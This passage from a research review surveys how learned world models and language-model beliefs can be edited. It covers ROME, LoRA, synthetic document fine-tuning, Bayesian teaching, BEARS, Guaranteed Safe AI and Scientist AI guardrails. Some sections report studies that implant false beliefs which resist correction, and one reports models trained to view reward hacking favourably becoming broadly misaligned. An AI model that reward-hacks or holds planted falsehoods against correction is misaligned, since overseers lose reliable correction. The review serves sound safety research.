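| Wall on the right | 0 | 4 | 17% | 65% |

Separating the attempts by whether there was a wall lowers the average entropy from 98% to 59%, so the system would accept "blocked on the right" as a useful distinction. The system also directs the player towards actions with few or mixed results. The counts guide both exploration and repair, and can suggest a variable that the model lacks.

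This works because the games are deterministic, so mixed results must mean the model has missed something. In a game with real randomness, the system might explain noise with false distinctions. One of its tests requires a group of at least three results that nearly all agree, but three fair coin tosses all agree a quarter of the time. Courtis and colleagues restrict their claims to deterministic games for this reason.

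They tested the system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to discover the rules and goals. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people need. All the versions below used the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Score | Levels completed | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 160 of 183 | 20 of 25 |
| Without the counts | 58.2% | 126 of 183 | 12 of 25 |

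Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% without either system. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.0004). Players without the counts often repeated familiar actions and never discovered a rule they needed. Replacing the counts with occasional random exploration did not help. That version scored 39% after 400 actions per game, compared with 53% for the version without counts and 66% for the full system. The full system also uses a lot of computation, up to two billion tokens (pieces of text) on a single game.

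A separate experiment measured how much work automatic repairs took. The researchers changed one game and compared three ways of organising its program: one large function, separate code for each type of object, and a flexible mixture guided by the counts. After a change to one object's behaviour, the mixture needed the fewest rewritten functions and the least new text from the language model. This advantage mostly disappeared when a new level introduced several mechanics at once. Strictly separate code was the least accurate on new situations, because many effects involve several objects. Dividing a program into small parts therefore makes repairs easier only if the parts match how the game works.

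### The list of objects

PoE-World learns from a list of objects with their positions and speeds, supplied by another program, OCAtari, rather than from the picture on the screen. OCAtari was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. If such a list omitted the skulls, no rule could mention them. The system might instead learn that players die at certain positions. An editor who deleted that rule would remove a useful warning, and the skulls would still be missing from the list.

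The other systems also depend on choices that people made. Colas and colleagues supplied the types of object and collision from which rules are built. Curtis and colleagues designed the description of each state and needed the hidden states to be revealed after each episode. OPINE-World depends less on such choices because it writes, and can revise, its own code for finding objects in the image. But a mistake in finding objects can produce the same mixed counts as a missing rule, so someone reading the counts can't tell which part to repair.

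### Has anyone edited these programs by hand?

None of these five studies tested whether people could find or correct a mistake in a learned program. They measured prediction, scores, the amount of data needed and, in OPINE-World, the cost of repairs by a language model. Curtis and colleagues argue that people can interpret and debug short programs, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Participants in Colas and colleagues' study wrote and read advice in English and never saw the model's rules. Chen and colleagues' CoExplain experiment let people rewrite rules, but those rules formed a small decision tree.

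The update methods also suggest that a person's edit might not last. Suppose no snake has appeared yet, and someone adds a correct rule to PoE-World that snakes kill the player. The rule's condition never holds in the data, so its weight does not affect the model's fit. The penalty on weights would push the rule's weight towards zero, and the system would delete the rule at the next refit unless someone had protected it. OPINE-World, which checks rules against the record, would accept the same rule, but it would also accept a rule that snakes are harmless.

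## Can beliefs be edited inside a neural language model?

A rule in a learned program occupies lines of code that a person can find, read and protect, but a fact in a neural language model has no such location. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a question about where someone studied, this produces a distribution over names of universities, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can read. But the model computes this distribution each time from weights that also produce its other answers. It stores no credence that an editor could overwrite, and no count of the evidence behind one.

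Researchers have nevertheless tried to correct single facts by changing the weights.

### What an edit does to the weights

ROME (rank-one model editing), a 2022 method, changes one matrix in one layer of the network. The matrix W turns a list of numbers k into another list, Wk, which later layers use. ROME treats k as a key that identifies a subject and Wk as a value that holds facts about it. For example, an editor could use ROME to change the network's stored information about where a woman called Grace Stone Coates studied.

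1. The editor finds a layer that matters for recalling facts, by garbling subjects' names and checking which internal values bring back the right answers.
2. The editor runs the network on several texts that mention Coates and averages the lists that reach W at the end of her name. This average is k.
3. An algorithm searches for a value v that makes the network name the new university, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the subject is.
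4. The algorithm replaces W with W + (v − Wk) × uᵀ, where u is a list of numbers chosen so that u·k = 1.

The new matrix turns k into Wk + (v − Wk) × 1, which is v, as intended. For any other key m, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (u·m). ROME sets u to keep this shift small for keys that occur in ordinary text. If u·m is 0.1 for another person's key, the output for that person shifts a tenth as far as the output for Coates.

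Small shifts can add up. After 1,000 edits of equal size, each with an overlap of 0.01, the total shift would be about a third of a full edit if the shifts were in random directions, and ten full edits if they were all in the same direction.

No step of the calculation uses the connection between universities and occupations. If most graduates of the new university are politicians, nothing in the edit makes the network more likely to call Coates a politician.

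Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further, can also change a fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, used a form of it called LoRA:

1. Keep the original weights fixed, and add to each chosen matrix a product of two lists, b × aᵀ, which starts at zero.
2. Give the network the prompt and read p, the probability of the new university.
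3. Move a and b a small step in the direction that reduces −ln p.
4. Repeat until there have been 40 steps.

Hase and colleagues call their version extremely similar to ROME, because both methods add a product of two lists to the same type of matrix.

### A world with known probabilities

To test whether an edit has the right consequences, we have to know what they should be. If a model learns that a new species is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a world in which they could calculate the correct probabilities.

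They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and linked five pairs of properties so that one affected the other. For example, a person's place of education affected their occupation, and their place of birth affected their citizenship. For each fact, the researchers generated ten short sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six used the fact's most common value, and the rest could use a different one. Other sentences labeled a statement true or false, or combined statements with "and", "or" and "not". The text covered 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens. A network with 83 million parameters, trained only on this text, learned more than 90% of the facts.

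The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It gives every possible value one pseudo-count and adds one for each sentence that names it. For a property that depends on another, it averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

Hase and colleagues edit this model by giving it extra sentences. They defined two weights for an edit, either 1,000 sentences or the smallest number that raises the new value's probability to at least 95%. All their reported results use the smallest number.

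Suppose there are ten possible universities, and six sentences say that Coates attended one of them while four name another. A third university, which no sentence mentions, has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. Adding 360 sentences that name it raises its probability to 361/380, or 95%. If 70% of its graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of other people, the probability that Coates is a politician rises from 13% to 67%.

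### From 97% to 1%

The researchers created 5,000 test cases. About half the edits repeated what the text already made most likely, and the others contradicted it. The table covers the cases where the edit should have changed the most probable answer to a related question about the same subject. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the Bayesian model's most probable answer.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probability error before | Probability error after |
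|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Related fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same property, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Related property, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Accuracy fell from 97% to 1% because the right answers changed and the network almost never gave the new ones. The fall does not mean that the edit erased the related facts. For example, Coates's most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the network's answer did not change. Across all 5,000 cases, including those where the related answer should have stayed the same, accuracy on related facts fell from 93% to 76%.

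Probability error is the average absolute difference between the network's probability and the Bayesian model's. If the network gives a claim 8% and the Bayesian model gives it 67%, the error is 0.59. If an edit raised the 8% to 30%, the top answer might still be wrong, but the error would fall to 0.37, so this measure can detect partial success. Before any edit, the network answered 97% of the related questions correctly, but its average error was 0.34, so its probabilities were already poor.

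The edited networks also gave inconsistent answers. One question asked for Coates's university, and another asked whether the statement about her new university was true. The probability of the new university in the first answer should match the probability of "true" in the second, but the average gap between them grew from 0.38 to 0.53.

These experiments used a small network and one editing method. The network memorised sentences with "and", "or" and "not" without learning what those words meant, and Hase and colleagues expected that a larger network might do better. Their Bayesian model was one of several reasonable choices, and it did not use evidence about Yale graduates in its estimates for Harvard.

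The comparison was also uneven. The Bayesian model received both the new fact and the number of sentences of evidence it should count as. The network was trained on the fact alone for 40 steps, so its edit did not distinguish a well-supported correction from a rumour.

### Which number is the credence?

An editor who knows the right credence must still decide whether the model should express it in its output probabilities or in words. Hase and colleagues describe a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could give the title a probability of 80%, or it could always produce the title followed by the words "I am 80% sure of it".

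Suppose the model should be 95% confident in the title. If training raises the title's probability from 80% to 95%, the model may still say it is 80% sure. Training it to say "95% sure" every time pushes the title's probability to 100%, which looks overconfident to anyone reading the token probabilities. Nobody knows whether a given model expresses its uncertainty in token probabilities or in words. Training on people's ratings of answers encourages models to state their uncertainty or leave it out, and can make the token probabilities less well calibrated.

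Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, base credence on token probabilities. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree and all the ways to disagree:

credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree)

If agreement has a probability of 60%, disagreement 15% and evasive answers 25%, the credence is 60/75, or 80%. Phrases such as "I am quite sure" do not count as agreement, because counting them would mix the credence with the model's report of it. A gap between the two is a fault that an editor might want to find. The definition uses only a model's answers, so it fails for a model that answers contrary to its beliefs.

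This gives people a credence they can read but not edit, since the number summarizes the model's outputs. It also leaves out how much evidence the credence is based on, since pseudo-counts of (1, 1) and (100, 100) would both give 50%.

### Must a language model be consistent?

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether inconsistency in a model is a mistake at all. They start from the idea that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. The standard for the internal states of a network trained only to predict text is instead how well they predict it, and the text contains many contradictions. They conclude that such a network has no beliefs in the relevant sense, so norms of consistent belief do not apply to it.

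Further training can reward truthful answers. Representing the truth then becomes part of the internal states' function, and consistency matters because contradictory statements can't all be true. The same argument can be made for credences using the Brier score, which is the sum of squared distances from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a model gives p a credence of 0.7 and "not p" a credence of 0.6. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the score whether p is true or false.

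| | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are alternatives that follow the rules and are more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. This is a reason to make a model's credences follow the rules if the model is meant to be accurate.

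Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this to Bayes' rule, because updating is a response to evidence and they find it unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. An edit is a change that someone makes from outside, but if the model aims at truth, its credences should still be consistent afterward. Hofweber and colleagues also raise the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be enough to make truth the standard.

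By this argument, the 83-million-parameter network was not irrational, because it was trained only to predict noisy text. The failure matters to anyone editing the network's beliefs whether or not it was irrational, because an edit that changes the university but not the occupation is incomplete.

### Consequences in larger models

Other tests, before and after Hase and colleagues' paper, found the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits from 2023, tests whether each edit also changes the related facts it should. For example, if an edit gives someone a new brother, the brother should also gain a sibling. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change weights got fewer than half of the related facts right. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses logical rules to generate questions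 about related facts, and also found that editing methods did significantly worse on these questions than on the edited facts.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the RippleEdits benchmark to two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Among facts successfully edited in both versions of a test, one model got 33% of the logical consequences right and the other got 50%. These figures are based on only nine and eight facts, respectively.

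A model can also infer the old answer from related facts that an edit left unchanged. *ThinkEval* (2025) has models reason step by step through connected facts, and shows that they can often deduce the original fact after an edit has supposedly removed it. For example, if a model still represents Coates as living beside her old university and studying under its professors, it could infer that university in a few steps. *PropMEND* (2025) tries to solve this problem by training a second network to produce weight changes that carry over to related facts.

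### Training on documents that assert a fact

Another approach, synthetic document fine-tuning, supplies a new fact's consequences as text. A language model describes a world where the fact is true, then writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the model to be edited trains on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the fact in unrelated answers.

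They compared this method with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, and with a persuasive prompt that asserted each false claim without changing the weights. They ran the comparison on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the edited models would use it in other tasks, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Document training and prompting both made models use the new facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It may have been at a disadvantage because it makes one-sentence edits, so the researchers had to split each multi-paragraph description into separate claims.

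The methods differed more when a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept asserting it, even after a warning that their training had included something false. Making a smaller model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect. The absurd facts were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

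Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple formulas that predict from a model's internal values whether a statement is true. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of the falsehoods but missed all the events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five earlier events. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods it was caught on, because the probes may have detected the unusual style of the synthetic documents instead.

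Slocum and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps its new belief despite arguments against it, but a well-corrected model should also change its mind when given good evidence. The facts trained into the model were false and the arguments against them were right, so a model that kept its new belief was resisting a correction. If someone trained a false fact into a model by mistake, talking to the model would probably not remove it.

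Document training can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Their scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed, so a locality test that used only those scores would have missed the damage.

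Training can change what a model says without changing the associations behind it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when later training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned, as models not trained on the documents do. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could add new associations predictably, but that trying to override existing ones had unpredictable effects.

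These studies provide little evidence about whether corrections last through many edits. Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in their main experiments, but someone maintaining a model would need to make thousands of corrections and check that the early ones still held.

### Training a model to imitate Bayes' rule

A language model can also take in evidence during a conversation without any change to its weights, but it often does so badly unless it has been specially trained. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option instead of working out what a particular user prefers.

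*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) addressed this by training models on the answers of an explicit Bayesian program. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) then examined what such a model had learned. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers. The user's hidden preferences are weights on departure time, duration, stops and price. The Bayesian program keeps a distribution over these weights and updates it after every choice.

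One copy of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, was trained on the program's recommendations, and another on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while guessing would give 33%. This measure favours the first copy, since it was trained on the program's recommendations. But the first copy may also have a real advantage, because early on the true choice often depends on preferences that no assistant could know yet, whereas the program's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far.

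Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to estimate the program's distribution from the model's internal values, and found it in the middle layers. They then tried to edit it. For each of the four features, they averaged the internal values from 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly one way, for example towards low prices. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own values across eight layers and a run of more than 30 tokens. The score below gives equal weight to cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and cases where it should not.

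| | Score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Trained on the program, own averages | 77% |
| Trained on the program, averages from the other model | 61% |
| Trained on true choices, own averages | 52% |
| Trained on true choices, averages from the other model | 61% |

A random change of the same size had almost no effect, so the content of the edit mattered. An edit at only one token and one layer also had no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but changing it there didn't affect the recommendation. Finding a belief somewhere in a network therefore doesn't show that it can be edited there.

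This is the closest any of these experiments came to editing a credence inside a language model, but its success was limited. The edit lasted for one answer, could only push a feature up or down, and required a Bayesian program to find the right examples. The user's choices also give "evidence" one clear meaning, which Hofweber and colleagues thought was missing. This evidence changes the model's internal values during a conversation, not its weights. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) draws a similar distinction, since a trained model may approximate Bayesian predictions without its training having applied Bayes' rule to the weights.

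Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave the program the beliefs their probes had read from the model, and had the program calculate the recommendation. Its recommendations scored 86%, compared with 84% for the model's own. For the model trained on true choices, this method raised the score from 69% to 78%. A person could change these beliefs before the program used them, although the researchers did not test this.

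*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) likewise trains a language model on a Bayesian teacher. The teacher recommends films and keeps a bell curve for each of eight weights that describe a person's taste. Someone could edit one of those curves directly in the teacher, but not in the language model.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

An editor can also leave the weights unchanged and keep facts in a database or documents, from which software copies relevant entries into the prompt. A person can read each entry, see where it came from and delete it without affecting the others. Each entry could also include a credence and a count of the evidence. *Memory in Large Language Models* reports that, on RippleEdits, methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better on related facts than methods that changed the weights.

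But the old fact remains in the weights and may conflict with the entry. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often abandoned the new fact under pressure. The new facts in their study were false, so the result does not show that models would abandon a true correction as readily.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the two approaches by training a single model to accept any new fact stated in a fixed part of its prompt. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing each document after a prompt that stated its fact. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86% with 10,000 training facts. The model abandoned the fact when challenged more often than models trained on documents about one fact, but it kept most of its ability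 to tell real things from invented ones.

Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as its source, because they wanted to place models in convincing artificial situations. Someone maintaining a store of facts would want answers to name their source, so that a reader knows which entry to check if an answer is wrong. The original model nearly always named the prompt when it used a fact from it.

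An external store also has to update facts that depend on an edited one. If an editor changes Coates's university but another entry still lists her as a Hollywood producer, the prompt may contain both the new university and the old occupation. The Bayesian model that Hase and colleagues used as a standard was itself an external store, with a count for every university and a table linking universities to occupations. Changing the counts for her university automatically updated her probable occupation, because the researchers had specified which properties depend on which, for five pairs of properties in an invented world.

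## Do large, abstract models stay readable when their structure is explicit?

The Bayesian model of universities and occupations was easy to correct because it had few parts and people had named all of them. A model of medicine or of an economy would need far more variables, and a learning algorithm would have to create many of them. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that explicit structure would do little to help people understand such a model.

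Wentworth's example is a small causal graph. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run a sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. He then replaces each name with a random string. The mathematics stays the same, and so does the output of any software that uses the graph. The same graph could describe how the season affects exercise and bedroom temperature, how those two affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. A reader can tell that the graph is about rain only from the labels, which the calculation doesn't use.

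Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. Someone studying a neural network might look for a unit that responds to trees, and someone with an unlabelled graph has the same task. Adding labels does not complete it, because a node called "tree" may not track trees. He thinks a familiar name can keep people from noticing that they don't know what a node represents, whereas with a neural network their ignorance is at least obvious.

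Without meaningful labels, an editor couldn't judge whether a suggested repair to the alarm network in Chan and Darwiche's experiments was plausible. The researchers rejected a repair that raised the prior probability of tampering to 80% because they knew what tampering was. If the variables had random strings for names, the program would suggest the same repair, but nobody could call 80% absurd for a variable named "kqv". Automatic updates would still work, since Bayes' rule doesn't use names.

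Some labels are better supported than others. In the pneumonia model, "age" is the name of a column that hospital staff filled in, and anyone who doubts a value can check how the staff obtained it. Nobody recorded values for a latent variable that an algorithm introduced, so its label can't be checked this way. Wentworth's argument therefore applies most strongly to latent variables, and large models would need many of them.

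### Does size or learning cause the problem?

One commenter on Wentworth's essay accepts the point about labels but objects to the title. A probabilistic program that needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either. At one minute per parameter, a person could check 5,000 in about 83 hours, but a trillion would take 1.9 million years.

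According to another comment, explicit models may not usually be so much smaller. A flexible probabilistic program should need about as many parameters as a neural network, except when people already understand the process being modeled well or when the data are too noisy to support a complicated model. The second exception matches Rudin's claim about noisy tabular data.

Defenders of explicit models also point to large systems that people can read. The Unity game engine models moving objects, Pixar's RenderMan models light, and GLEAMviz models the spread of epidemics. Perhaps no single person understands all of any one of these systems, but engineers can find the part responsible for a fault and change it, so size alone doesn't make a model unreadable.

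However, people wrote these systems and named the parts as they went. Even then, names can become inaccurate. If a game fails to reset a variable called "on_ground" when the player jumps, the variable still marks the player as on the ground, and the game malfunctions. A learning algorithm that modelled the whole world would have to produce billions of parts without anyone naming them. Some would represent things for which there may be no words, such as the hunches a mathematician uses to choose a method. PoE-World's 4,000 lines of learned code are readable one function at a time, but they describe a game whose objects another program had already listed.

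A person can also follow a calculation without having a general account of it. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. Anyone can read an entry such as 7 × 8 = 56. But even if the program passes 120 tests, its users have little reason to trust the next answer, because no rule connects the entries. People trust an ordinary calculator because a short method explains all its answers and tests have confirmed that it follows the method. The lookup table has explicit structure and correct labels, but it lacks a rule short enough to check.

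### Different causes, same data

More data will not necessarily determine what a latent variable means, because many models with latent variables are not identifiable. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data, so that enough data could single out the right setting.

Suppose a model's only data is whether the pavement is wet each morning, and it is wet on 30% of days. The table shows two explanations that use a latent variable called "rain".

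| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 30% | 60% |
| Pavement wet if it rained | 100% | 50% |
| Pavement wet if it did not rain | 0% | 0% |
| Pavement wet overall | 30% | 30% |

If each day is independent of the others, any given record of wet and dry mornings has the same probability under both explanations. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the odds between A and B stay at their prior value however many mornings are recorded, though a single reading from a rain gauge could change them.

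An algorithm that reports only the best-fitting model might return A or B, depending on where its search began. A person reading "rain: 30%" would not know that 60% fits equally well. An algorithm that keeps a posterior over both models would show this ambiguity, which is an advantage of explicit uncertainty. The person would then know to measure the rain directly before editing either number.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

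The same problem affects neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with written rules. The network identifies concepts in an input, and the rules derive an answer from them. The training data usually contain the right answers but not the right concepts, so the concepts are latent variables even though people have named them.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. A network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still choose the right action every time. They call this a reasoning shortcut. It becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with a different rule, such as one that lets the car ignore red lights in an emergency.

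| Camera shows | Concept the network reports | Action under the original rule | Action under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Green light | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go |

The last action could kill someone, although both rules are correct as written. The concept itself has the wrong meaning, whereas in leakage a concept's value carries extra information. Under the original rule, the car would stop both before and after someone corrected "red light" to "pedestrian", so a test that compared only actions would miss the fault.

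Several meanings can fit the same training data. Suppose a network can assign each handwritten digit any value from 0 to 4, and we train it only on the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three different assignments get both sums right.

| | Reads "2" as | Reads "3" as | Reads "4" as | Answer for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

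Training longer on the same two sums would never favour the correct reading. Either one example of 3 + 4 = 7 or one labelled picture of a 2 would be enough to rule out both shortcuts.

### Turning the ambiguity into uncertainty

Labelling every concept prevents shortcuts, but it costs a lot. Marconato and colleagues instead try to make models uncertain about the concepts that shortcuts affect. Their method, BEARS, trains several networks in turn and averages them. Each new network maximises

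log-likelihood of the right answers + γ₁ × KL(its concepts ‖ the ensemble's average) + γ₂ × entropy of its concepts

The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards a network for reading the concepts differently from the ensemble, and the third rewards it for predicting them with less certainty. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms. If only one reading gives correct answers, the networks must all use it. If several readings do, the networks can use different ones, and their average shows the disagreement.

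With the three readings above, an ideal ensemble would give the first digit an equal chance of being 2, 3 or 4. A user would also need to know which digit values go together. Every complete reading gives 5 for the picture of 2 + 3, but if software sampled each digit's value separately, the total would be 5 only a third of the time. An editor who changes one digit's meaning therefore has to change the others to match.

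Marconato and colleagues tested the method on sums of digits from 0 to 4, using selected pairs that fixed the meaning of only the 0. They also tested it on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images. The table shows calibration error for DeepProbLog, a system that applies its rules with probabilistic logic. The ordinary ensemble encourages its networks to differ without accounting for the rules.

| Calibration error | DeepProbLog alone | With an ordinary ensemble | With BEARS |
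|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, in familiar sums | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| Digits, in new sums | 87% | 77% | 38% |
| Answers to familiar sums | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Answers to new sums | 92% | 83% | 39% |
| Concepts in driving images | 84% | 79% | 58% |

Before BEARS, the system answered at least 90% of the familiar sums correctly but identified only about 43% of the digits. Its answers to those sums were well calibrated, so its confidence in them didn't show that it was misidentifying digits. BEARS made the system unsure of every digit except 0, as it should have been. But it also made the answers to familiar sums slightly less well calibrated, and the errors for concepts, 37% and 58%, were still large. An ensemble of 5 to 10 networks was enough for these results, although the theory behind the method may require as many networks as there are shortcuts.

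The better-calibrated uncertainty also helped to choose which concepts a person should label, so fewer labels were needed to correct them. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers first trained the system on 10 labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects it was least sure about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without BEARS, choosing objects by the system's own uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random, and both methods levelled off at around 75%.

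### Concepts that no hypothesis contains

BEARS chooses among interpretations of a fixed list of concepts. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road and the list contains only green lights, red lights and pedestrians. Networks that have learned to stop for obstacles might split evenly between "red light" and "pedestrian". The car would stop, and a person would see that the model was unsure, but the correct probability for both concepts is zero. If all the networks classified the tree as a pedestrian, a person would see no sign of a problem.

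Designers could reserve some probability, perhaps 5%, for "something else". To apply Bayes' rule, they would then need the probability of each observation if something else were true. An undefined hypothesis doesn't supply that number, so someone has to invent it. If it's set too high, the model will abandon good explanations too easily, and if it's set too low, the reserved probability will hardly ever rise when a concept is missing. Even when it does rise, it doesn't show that the missing concept is a tree.

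Two proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on probabilistic models of the world, so they inherit these problems on a much larger scale.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that powerful AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft do. This requires a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. The AI system can remain unreadable, because the proof concerns what it does in the world model. People therefore have to trust the world model, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues write that it should ideally be interpretable.

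How much of a world model a person must read depends on its type. The types are ranked by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | How people would check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the software | No model to check |
| 1 | A trained simulator | They can't see how it works |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models | Test whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed |
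| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning | Experts in each field audit all of it |
| 4 | Models that simplify the laws of physics | Formal proof that the simplification is sound |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No model to check |

Only level 3 requires people to read the whole model. The level 2 test can show that known scientific theories have a reasonable probability, but it doesn't require anyone to read the model's other hypotheses. A safety engineer could pass a model at level 2 without learning what most of its variables mean.

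To build such models, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, as in the experiments on learned games. They expect the main difficulty to be accuracy. They also doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since it would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to describe a set of things people might do, without probabilities, and to require that the system be safe whichever of them happens. For example, a model of a pedestrian could include only the assumption that the person moves at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. Anyone can read and correct that limit, but a car that allows for every such movement will have to drive slowly past a bus stop.

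A proof also holds only as far as the world model does. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone has to supply ε, and the model's own distribution can't provide it if the error comes from a concept the model lacks.

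Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second answer shows at most that accurate models can exist. The dangerous system might make its predictions with billions of unlabelled weights, so its success would not show that people could audit an equally accurate model.

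Worden objects that a world model needs to cover society and people's minds as well as physics, because many harms from AI would come through people's reactions. He also argues that the model must consist of symbols or conventional software, because nobody can form a manageable theory of a large neural network. These two demands are hard to meet together, since Dalrymple and colleagues expect readable models to be least accurate about social life. The hand-built models they cite cover much narrower settings, such as the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars.

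### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why the guardrail would use probabilities where Guaranteed Safe AI might use a formal proof. A complete specification of unacceptable behaviour could require an exponentially long list, so any written specification will have gaps. The guardrail would therefore block an action if the probability of a violation were too high under any plausible interpretation of the specification.

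Suppose "harm" has three interpretations with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and an action would cause harm under them with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%. The average risk is about 0.4%, below a limit of 1%. The guardrail would still block the action because its risk under the third interpretation exceeds the limit. This makes the guardrail cautious when the specification is ambiguous, as long as the correct interpretation is among those it considers.

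Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. Its variables are statements in ordinary language, each either true or false. It has four main parts:

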